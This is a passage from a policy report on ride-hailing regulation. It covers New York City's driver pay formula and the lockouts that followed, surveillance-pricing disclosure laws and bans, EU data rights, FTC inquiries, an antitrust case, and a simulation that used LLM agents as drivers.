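The utilization term was also meant to give companies a reason to keep the number of drivers in line with demand, an aim listed in the Center for New York City Affairs' *Revised Expense Model*, which updates the research behind the standard. If companies signed up too many drivers, utilization would fall and the minimum for every trip would rise.

Uber and Lyft kept recruiting drivers. When utilization then got too low, the companies stopped some drivers from logging in or cut them off partway through a shift. The commission says this happened at least twice, in 2019 and 2024. More shared rides would also have raised utilization, but shared rides fell by about 95 percent after the rules began.

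The details of the old rule made lockouts especially attractive. Each January the commission calculated utilization for the previous year. If it was at least 53 percent, the formula divided by 58 percent. If it was lower, then for the next year the formula divided by the actual figure instead. Suppose drivers spent 1.9 million hours logged in and carried passengers for 1 million of them. Utilization is 52.6 percent, so minimum pay goes up by about 10 percent. If the companies keep drivers off the apps for 20,000 idle hours, about 1 percent of the total, utilization rises to 53.2 percent and the increase doesn't happen.

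Utilization was a proxy for how well the companies used drivers' time, and lockouts improved the proxy while making many drivers worse off. A driver locked out for an hour loses an hour of work, but that hour no longer counts in the formula. Lockouts could also spread from one company to the other, since drivers locked out of one app would log into its rival and lower utilization there.

In June 2025 the commission voted unanimously for new rules, which took effect on August 1, according to amNewYork. A company that plans to keep a driver off its app on a given day must give 72 hours' notice. Once a driver starts, the company must keep the app open to that driver for 16 hours, and the period starts again after eight hours offline. The commission chose 16 hours because many drivers work the morning and evening rush with a long break between them. Companies can still remove drivers for misconduct,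 missing licenses or refusing too many trips. Each violation of the rules carries a $500 fine.

Uber and Lyft argued that the rules interfered with their business. The commission replied that drivers buy or rent cars expecting full-time work, and that the rules don't guarantee them access to the apps. This lack of guaranteed access is also the rules' main limit, because a company with too many drivers can still shut some of them out for a day with three days' notice.

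The commission also stopped adjusting utilization rates automatically. It fixed them at 53.3 percent for time and 68.5 percent for distance, based on the most recent 12 months without lockouts, and will change them only through a public rulemaking. The commission says that treating distance separately brings New York into line with places that use similar formulas, citing pay studies for Seattle and Minnesota, and that ending the automatic adjustment also brings the city closer to other jurisdictions' approach.

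Fixed rates remove the reward for a lockout, but they also remove the penalty for recruiting too many drivers. At $0.681 a minute, a driver who carries passengers 53.3 percent of the time earns $21.78 per logged-in hour from the time part of the formula. If new drivers push utilization down to 48 percent, that falls to $19.61. The old formula would eventually have made the companies pay for the extra waiting. Under fixed rates, the minimum for each trip stays the same and drivers bear the cost until the commission acts.

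### Who gained from the 2025 revision

The commission announced that the revision raised minimum pay by about 5 percent for a 7.5-mile, 30-minute trip. A driver commenting on NYC Rules, the city's rulemaking website, called the 5 percent claim misleading because the rate per mile had fallen by 12 percent. Both figures are right, but the 5 percent compares the new minimum with the 2024 minimum, and pay had already gone up with inflation in March 2025. The commission's *Driver Pay Rates* shows that on August 1 the rate per mile fell from $1.414 to $1.241 and the rate per minute rose from $0.605 to $0.659.

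The rate per mile fell because drivers cover fewer empty miles than empty minutes, as waiting at the curb takes time but no fuel. For the commission's sample trip, the August change raised the July minimum by only about 1 percent. Trips that averaged more than about 19 miles an hour paid less than before, and slower trips paid more. The minimum for a 15-mile, 30-minute airport trip dropped by about a dollar. The new rates match drivers' costs more fairly on average, but drivers who relied on airport trips earned less.

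### Evidence on fares, trips and hourly pay

The minimum for the sample trip was 26 percent higher in August 2025 than in 2019, according to the commission's figures, though much of that increase only kept pace with consumer prices. A higher minimum per trip doesn't necessarily mean that drivers earn more per hour. The trip figure also doesn't account for what drivers lost during hours when the companies locked them out.

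Lyft warned in 2025 that higher pay would force it to raise fares, which would reduce the number of rides and leave drivers with less work. The commission answered that companies had predicted this for almost seven years and that it hadn't seen enough evidence that they were right. The commission was defending its own rule, and it didn't compare New York with a similar city that had no minimum. Ridership also fell and recovered with the pandemic during those years, so comparing ridership before and after the rule would reveal little about its effect. Lyft's prediction has a similar problem, because the company acknowledged that demand was already falling for other reasons.

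The best evidence on the mechanism concerns fares rather than pay floors. Hall, Horton and Knoepfle found that extra waiting soon eliminated nearly all of drivers' hourly gain from a higher standard fare. The same could happen with a pay floor in a city where anyone can start driving. New York limits the number of vehicles, which should let drivers keep more of an increase, but the lockouts show that companies can also respond by rationing work.

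A useful evaluation would compare cities with and without a minimum pay rule and track fares, riders' waits, completed trips and drivers' earnings over all the hours they tried to work. New York's 2025 rules make that last measure easier to calculate, because companies must now report when they keep a driver from becoming available and why. The listed reasons include "supply management".

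## Disclosure rules, data rights and limits on personalized prices

Regulators can also control which data a pricing algorithm uses and what the company must reveal about it. American lawmakers have focused on personalized pricing, which their bills usually call surveillance pricing. They introduced more than 100 such bills in 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Clean-Up on Aisle Three* (2026). Most of the bans that passed cover groceries, and few rules apply to ride-hailing.

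### New York's label

New York State lets companies personalize prices but requires them to disclose it. Since November 10, 2025, a business whose algorithm sets a price using a consumer's personal data has had to display the sentence "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data."

Only the state attorney general can enforce the rule, which is in the New York State Senate's *Section 349-A* (2025). The attorney general must first send the company a letter with a deadline for fixing the violation. If the company misses the deadline, a court can order it to comply and fine it up to $1,000 per violation.

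Under the law's exception for ride-hailing, location data don't count as personal data if a company uses them "solely to calculate the fare based on mileage and trip duration." Data Protection Report, a legal blog, reads this as exempting ride-hailing companies that use location to set trip prices. But a surge fare also depends on how many riders and drivers are near the pickup point, so on a literal reading the exception wouldn't cover it.

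Uber shows the label to New Yorkers but calls the law "poorly drafted and ambiguous," according to TechCrunch's *New York state law takes aim at personalized pricing*. The label doesn't prove that Uber personalizes base fares, which the company denies. It could mean that Uber targeted a promotion or only that it used the rider's location to calculate a surge. The wording is the same in each case and doesn't specify which data Uber used or whether the data raised the price. If nearly every fare carries the label, it can't help a rider choose between fares.

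Retailers challenged the law as a violation of free speech, and a federal court dismissed the case in October 2025. The court found that the required disclosure was accurate and uncontroversial, helped prevent confusion and wasn't unduly burdensome. The ruling makes it easier for other states to require short labels. A law requiring companies to publish their whole pricing formula would probably be harder to defend, because it would burden them more and could expose trade secrets.

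### Bans on personalized prices

Maryland, Connecticut and New Jersey passed bans in 2026, but none covers ride fares. The table uses the Future of Privacy Forum's account of the state laws.

| Law | Whom it covers | Does it reach ride fares? | Who enforces it | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maryland ban | Large food stores and grocery delivery services | No | Attorney general | October 1, 2026 |
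| Connecticut ban | Retailers of goods and food delivery services | No | Attorney general | February 1, 2027 |
| Connecticut label | Anyone doing business in the state | Yes, if personal data raise the fare | Attorney general | February 1, 2027 |
| New Jersey ban | Anyone selling groceries and household supplies | No | Attorney general and consumers who sue | August 1, 2027 |

Connecticut put both its ban and its disclosure rule in a wider privacy bill, SB 4. The ban applies to sellers of "tangible personal property," so it doesn't cover rides, but the disclosure rule also applies to services. The required label, "This price was increased using your personal data," is more useful than New York's because it shows that the price went up. A company doesn't have to show the label for a discount or when the price is the "bona fide market price." Uber or Lyft could argue that a surge fare is a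 market price.

Seattle's council also voted for a ban in September 2026, but it applies to grocery retailers (KIRO 7, *City of Seattle votes to ban grocery retailers from using personal data*, 2026).

New York City went further on November 12, 2026, when its council voted 44 to 5 to bar retailers and other businesses from using personal data to charge people different amounts for the same product. *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the city's consumer and worker protection department could fine companies up to $1,000 per violation. The ban applies both online and in stores, according to *NYC Council passes ban on 'surveillance pricing' that relies on personal data* (Kim, 2026). *Julie Menin's surveillance pricing ban passes the council* (Tissera, 2026) reports that Uber was among the companies that argued against the ban.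 Uber's opposition suggests that it expected the ban to affect its prices. The bill still had to become law after the vote, though Mayor Zohran Mamdani had welcomed its passage.

The council cited a whistleblower from a major ride-hailing company who said its app charged riders more when their phone batteries were low. An insider's account is stronger evidence than the Belgian newspaper's test of two phones, though Uber and Lyft deny using battery level to set base fares.

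New York's legislature had passed a similar ban in June. Law360's *NY Bill To Ban Surveillance Pricing Heads To Gov.'s Desk* says it covers certain products and services. Governor Kathy Hochul still hadn't signed it in mid-November, and supporters worried that she would weaken it if she did.

### The discount exception

Uber and Lyft say they personalize only promotions, so the effect of these laws on rides depends largely on how the laws treat discounts. In the earlier example with three riders, the platform raised the base fare to $32 and then gave the second and third riders discounts of different sizes.

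Connecticut's label wouldn't appear on any of those fares, because the platform used personal data only to give discounts. New York's label also covers discounts, so the second and third riders would see it. The first rider pays the most but might not see it, unless the law counts withholding a discount as using that rider's data to set the price.

New Jersey's grocery law has a stricter test for discounts. A discount must either have public conditions and be open to everyone in a broadly defined group who meets them, or come through a loyalty program with uniform terms. A similar rule for rides would stop a platform from privately choosing who gets $10 off. It would also stop harmless private discounts, such as keeping the base fare at $22 and offering the third rider a trip for $13. The platform could still offer that discount to all students, for example, but some people who didn't need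 it would get it too.

New York City's bill allows "bona fide discounts and rewards that are legitimate and transparent." If the city accepts any reduction from a posted fare as genuine, a platform could keep personalizing prices through promotions. To prevent this, the city would need to check whether the platform had raised its base fare to make room for the discounts.

### Colorado's rules on pay and prices

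Colorado has one ride-hailing disclosure law in force, SB 24-75, which dates from 2024. It requires platforms to tell drivers what the rider paid for a trip and what the driver received, and the state's labor department enforces it. Drivers can use those figures to calculate the platform's take rate (before insurance) on each trip, but the law doesn't limit that rate. In 2026 the governor vetoed a much broader bill that the legislature had passed.

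The vetoed bill, HB 26-1210, would have restricted personalized prices and pay. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Prohibit Surveillance Price & Wage Setting* (2026), it covered algorithms that analyze data about people's personal characteristics, online behavior or biometrics. Companies could still have varied prices by showing that the differences reflected costs, such as the time a ride takes, or came from discounts with public conditions.

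The pay rule was stricter. To set individual pay, a company could have used only data directly related to a worker's seniority or tasks, and it would have had to disclose which data it considered and how. Workers could have challenged inaccurate data. The rule would have allowed Uber to pay more for a distant pickup but not to pay a driver less for having accepted low offers before.

That protection is the main argument for the bill, because a driver has almost no way to detect such a practice from the offers on one phone. The bill also put the burden of proof on the company, which has the records.

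The case against these limits is that companies also use personal data to make better offers. A platform might pay a bonus to bring back a driver who has stopped working, but that bonus would be based on the driver's absence rather than on seniority or the task. CCIA makes a similar argument about discounts for riders with less money. The bill allowed discounts based on need, but only through a specified program. If companies had to justify every difference in price, they could also offer fewer discounts, including ones that helped people.

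The House approved the final version 41 to 23, and the Senate had passed it 19 to 15. Governor Jared Polis vetoed it on June 2, 2026. Neither vote had reached the two-thirds majority needed to override a veto.

### Publishing trip records

Disclosures to individual drivers cover only that driver's trips, but Chicago and New York City publish records of millions of trips. New York's records include the fare and the driver's pay, so anyone can compare the two across the city. Chicago's include fares but not pay. To protect riders' privacy, Chicago also rounds fares and times, and because times are rounded to 15 minutes, researchers can't check whether two people saw different prices at the same moment.

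The Workers' Algorithm Observatory, the Princeton group that analyzed Oregon trips, wants legislators to require similar data from platforms elsewhere and to protect the people who analyze it. Platforms object that publishing the data could expose riders, drivers and trade secrets. The group replies that there are ways to protect privacy, and that a company can release trip data without releasing its algorithm.

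These records cover only completed trips, so they leave out the offers that drivers refused and the fares that riders rejected.

### European rights to data and explanations

Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to copies of their personal data. Britain kept this right after leaving the European Union, and the Oxford audit of Uber drivers' pay relied on it. The GDPR also restricts decisions that a computer makes about people without meaningful human involvement, if the decisions have legal or similarly significant effects on them. They can ask for meaningful information about the logic behind such decisions.

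Drivers used these rights against Uber and Ola in the Netherlands. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ordered Uber to explain how it used drivers' data to assign trips and set upfront prices. It ordered Ola to explain automated decisions that used drivers' earnings profiles and estimated risk of fraud. The companies couldn't refuse simply by calling the information a trade secret. The court didn't decide whether drivers' pay was fair.

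In November 2025, Worker Info Exchange, the nonprofit that helped with the Oxford audit, demanded that Uber stop using its algorithmic pay system in Europe and threatened a collective claim in Amsterdam. A Dutch fine in August 2026 concerned driver suspensions, not prices.

The EU's Platform Work Directive gives drivers a right to have automated decisions explained to them without having to request it or go to court. Platforms must tell workers the main parameters of these decisions, including those on pay and the pricing of tasks, how much each parameter matters, and how a worker's own behavior affects the result. *When Disclosure Is Compulsory* (Wang and Fielbaum, 2026) explains that platforms have to describe the logic but don't have to publish formulas. Member states had to put the directive into national law by December 2, 2026, and national authorities enforce it.

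A platform might comply with a disclosure rule by giving drivers a notice that pay depends mostly on a trip's distance and duration, then on the distance to the pickup, then on demand at the destination. The notice would help a driver who gets £32 from a £64 fare understand the offer better, but the driver couldn't use it to calculate what the trip should have paid. Access to recent trip records can be more useful for that calculation, as the Oxford audit's pay predictions showed.

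### What happens when AI agents read the rules

Wang and Fielbaum, at the University of Sydney, simulated a platform that offers idle drivers money to move to another zone, and tested how drivers' behavior would change if they knew how the platform chose those offers. They didn't test the effect of disclosing a pay formula.

The researchers represented each driver with an AI agent, a language model instructed to maximize the driver's income after costs. At each decision, the agent received a description of the market and chose to accept a trip, accept a relocation offer, stay put or drive elsewhere unpaid. In half of the tests, it also received six paragraphs explaining the platform's rules in about as much detail as the directive requires. The agents answered every question correctly when tested on their understanding of the rules.

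The main simulation had 500 drivers in Manhattan and 52,461 ride requests, sampled from taxi records for one day in March 2016. It compared two rules for relocating drivers. Under the reactive rule, the platform sends drivers to zones that have just lost requests because no driver was available. Under the anticipatory rule, the platform forecasts demand and pays a driver to move only if it expects to earn more than the move costs.

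| Effect of disclosure | Reactive rule | Anticipatory rule |
|---|---|---|
| Relocation offers accepted | 22% → 75% | 19% → 73% |
| Platform profit per day | $148,040 → $142,620 | $150,960 → $151,290 |
| Average driver's daily income | Down $2.80 | Up $4.70 |
| Share of requests served | Down 0.2 points | Up 0.3 points |

Platform profit here means commission minus relocation payments. Under the reactive rule, drivers who didn't know the rules often declined a relocation payment and then drove, unpaid, to where the platform wanted them. Once they knew the rules, they accepted the payments. The platform paid out $3,430 more a day, and its commission fell by $1,990, partly because drivers often reached a zone after its rush had ended.

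Explaining a rule helps drivers respond to it, but disclosure had only a small effect on drivers, who earned roughly $600 a day. The choice of rule mattered more. With the rules disclosed, switching from the reactive to the anticipatory rule raised platform profit by 6.1 percent and lowered driver income by 2.6 percent.

Wang and Fielbaum also gave AI agents to only 100 of the 500 drivers, while the other 400 followed every instruction. Under the reactive rule without disclosure, drivers with agents earned $20.80 a day more than if everyone had complied, and the others lost $4.50. Disclosure cut the gain to $7.10 and the loss to $2.70. Under the anticipatory rule, drivers with agents gained about $90 and the others also gained slightly, because the agents found passengers whom the platform would otherwise have missed.

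The simulation leaves out the most contentious parts of ride-hailing pay. The platform took a fixed commission, passengers accepted every fare, and drivers couldn't log off. Real drivers who understood a surge formula might log off together to trigger a surge, as drivers reportedly did at Reagan National Airport. People may also read and use a notice less consistently than AI agents do. The results give platforms a reason to test their relocation rules before disclosing them, but don't show how disclosing a pay formula would affect wages.

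### US federal action

The FTC has brought cases that restrict what ride-hailing companies can claim about drivers' pay, but not how they set it. In October 2024 it accused Lyft of advertising hourly earnings based on what the top fifth of its drivers made, which overstated most drivers' earnings by as much as 30 percent. Lyft agreed to pay $2.1 million. In a statement on the case, Khan, Slaughter and Bedoya, then three of the agency's five commissioners, traced its work in this area to a 2017 case over Uber's allegedly deceptive wage claims, which Uber settled for $20 million.

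The FTC says Congress hasn't given it the power to ban personalized prices completely. The *Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Enforcement Policy Statement Regarding Personalized Pricing* (2026), issued in August, relies on the agency's power to stop unfair or deceptive practices. Under the proposal, where consumers reasonably expect prices not to depend on their personal data, a company that personalizes them should disclose this, the basis for doing so, and the types of data it uses. That would be much more informative than the single sentence New York requires.

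The proposal assumes that consumers expect ride-hailing fares to vary between neighborhoods with supply and demand, so it would not apply to ordinary surge pricing. It could apply if a company raised a fare because of a rider's estimated income, or presented such an increase as a discount. But the duty to disclose depends on what riders expect, so if they come to assume that every fare is personalized, a company could argue that it no longer has to tell them.

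The proposal doesn't settle how to judge a discount when the ordinary fare changes constantly. Consumer Reports had asked the FTC in July for clearer guidance on how companies can offer discounts in such markets, or whether they should offer them at all.

On October 28, 2026, the FTC (2026) ordered nine companies to explain how they use personal data to set prices and pay. *FTC to probe major companies over personalized pricing and pay* (Smalley, 2026) reports that Uber and Lyft are among them. The companies must document the "inputs, tools and procedures" they use, and the agency can ask a federal court to enforce the orders. *FTC Orders 9 Companies to Explain Personalized Pricing* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) notes that the agency is also interested in whether platforms use drivers' phone habits or past acceptances to set their pay. The companies have 45 days to respond, until around mid-December.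 The orders are part of a study and don't accuse any company of breaking the law.

Members of Congress have asked similar questions. James Comer, the Republican chairman of the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Uber's and Lyft's chief executives in March 2026, according to the committee's September letter to the FTC (House Oversight Committee, 2026). In October Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, extended a separate inquiry to ride-hailing and asked for answers by November 5. *Pallone Continues Inquiry into Surveillance Pricing Practices* (House Energy and Commerce Committee Democrats, 2026) cites the finding that riders saw different fares for the same trip. Companies could decline to answer Pallone because, as a member of the minority, he couldn't issue a subpoena, but the FTC can compel them to answer.

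### An antitrust challenge to the algorithm

Antitrust law offers another way to challenge a platform's control over prices. In December 2015, Spencer Meyer, an Uber passenger, sued Travis Kalanick, then Uber's chief executive. In *Meyer v. Kalanick*, Meyer relied on Uber's own position that its drivers were independent businesses. Such businesses normally have to compete on price, but Uber's drivers all charged what its algorithm set. Meyer argued that by joining Uber on those terms, the drivers had in effect agreed to fix prices, and that Kalanick had organized the agreement.

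In March 2016 Judge Jed Rakoff let the case proceed. Uber later joined it as a defendant and argued that Meyer had accepted private arbitration when he registered for the app. An appeals court agreed, and the case went to an arbitrator, who ruled for Uber in 2020. No court held a trial on whether the pricing algorithm amounted to price fixing.

The theory doesn't depend on whether fares were high or whether Uber used personal data. It also doesn't apply to drivers who are employees, because a company can set prices for work its employees do. If Meyer had won, a likely remedy would have been to let drivers set their own fares, which Uber struggled to make work in California.

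Some lawmakers have started to regulate shared pricing algorithms directly. New Jersey passed a law in July 2026 that bars landlords from using them to coordinate rents, but it doesn't apply to ride-hailing.

### Output, data, explanation and objective

| What a rule controls | Examples | What the platform can still choose |
|---|---|---|
| Output: the fare or the pay | New York's emergency cap, India's fare limits, New York City's pay formula | Any price within the limits |
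| Data: what the algorithm may use | New York City's bill, Colorado's vetoed bill | Any price based on permitted data |
| Explanation: what people can find out | New York's and Connecticut's labels, Colorado's trip disclosures, published trip records, GDPR rights, the Platform Work Directive | Any price, if it makes the required disclosures |
| Objective: what the algorithm maximizes | None of these laws | The objective itself |

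A rule on data use can stop a platform from using a driver's acceptance history to set pay, but the platform can still pursue the same goal without personal data. A platform required to explain how it sets pay could likewise list every factor without disclosing whether the algorithm uses them to maximize trips or profit.

New York City's original pay formula came closest to changing platforms' incentives, but the companies were still free to maximize profit and responded by locking drivers out of their apps.

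The FTC's October orders may come closest to examining the pricing algorithm's objective, since an account of the "tools and procedures" behind prices could include it. The Amsterdam court's order to explain upfront pricing could also have revealed part of the objective, but that order concerned how Uber used drivers' data.

A formula may not be enough to identify the objective, because a company also makes choices when it tests changes to its algorithm. Suppose a platform tests two versions and adopts the more profitable one unless completed trips fall by more than 1 percent. The platform is then maximizing profit with a limit on lost trips, even if neither version's code mentions profit. To identify the objective, a regulator would need the code, the test results and the rules for choosing between versions.
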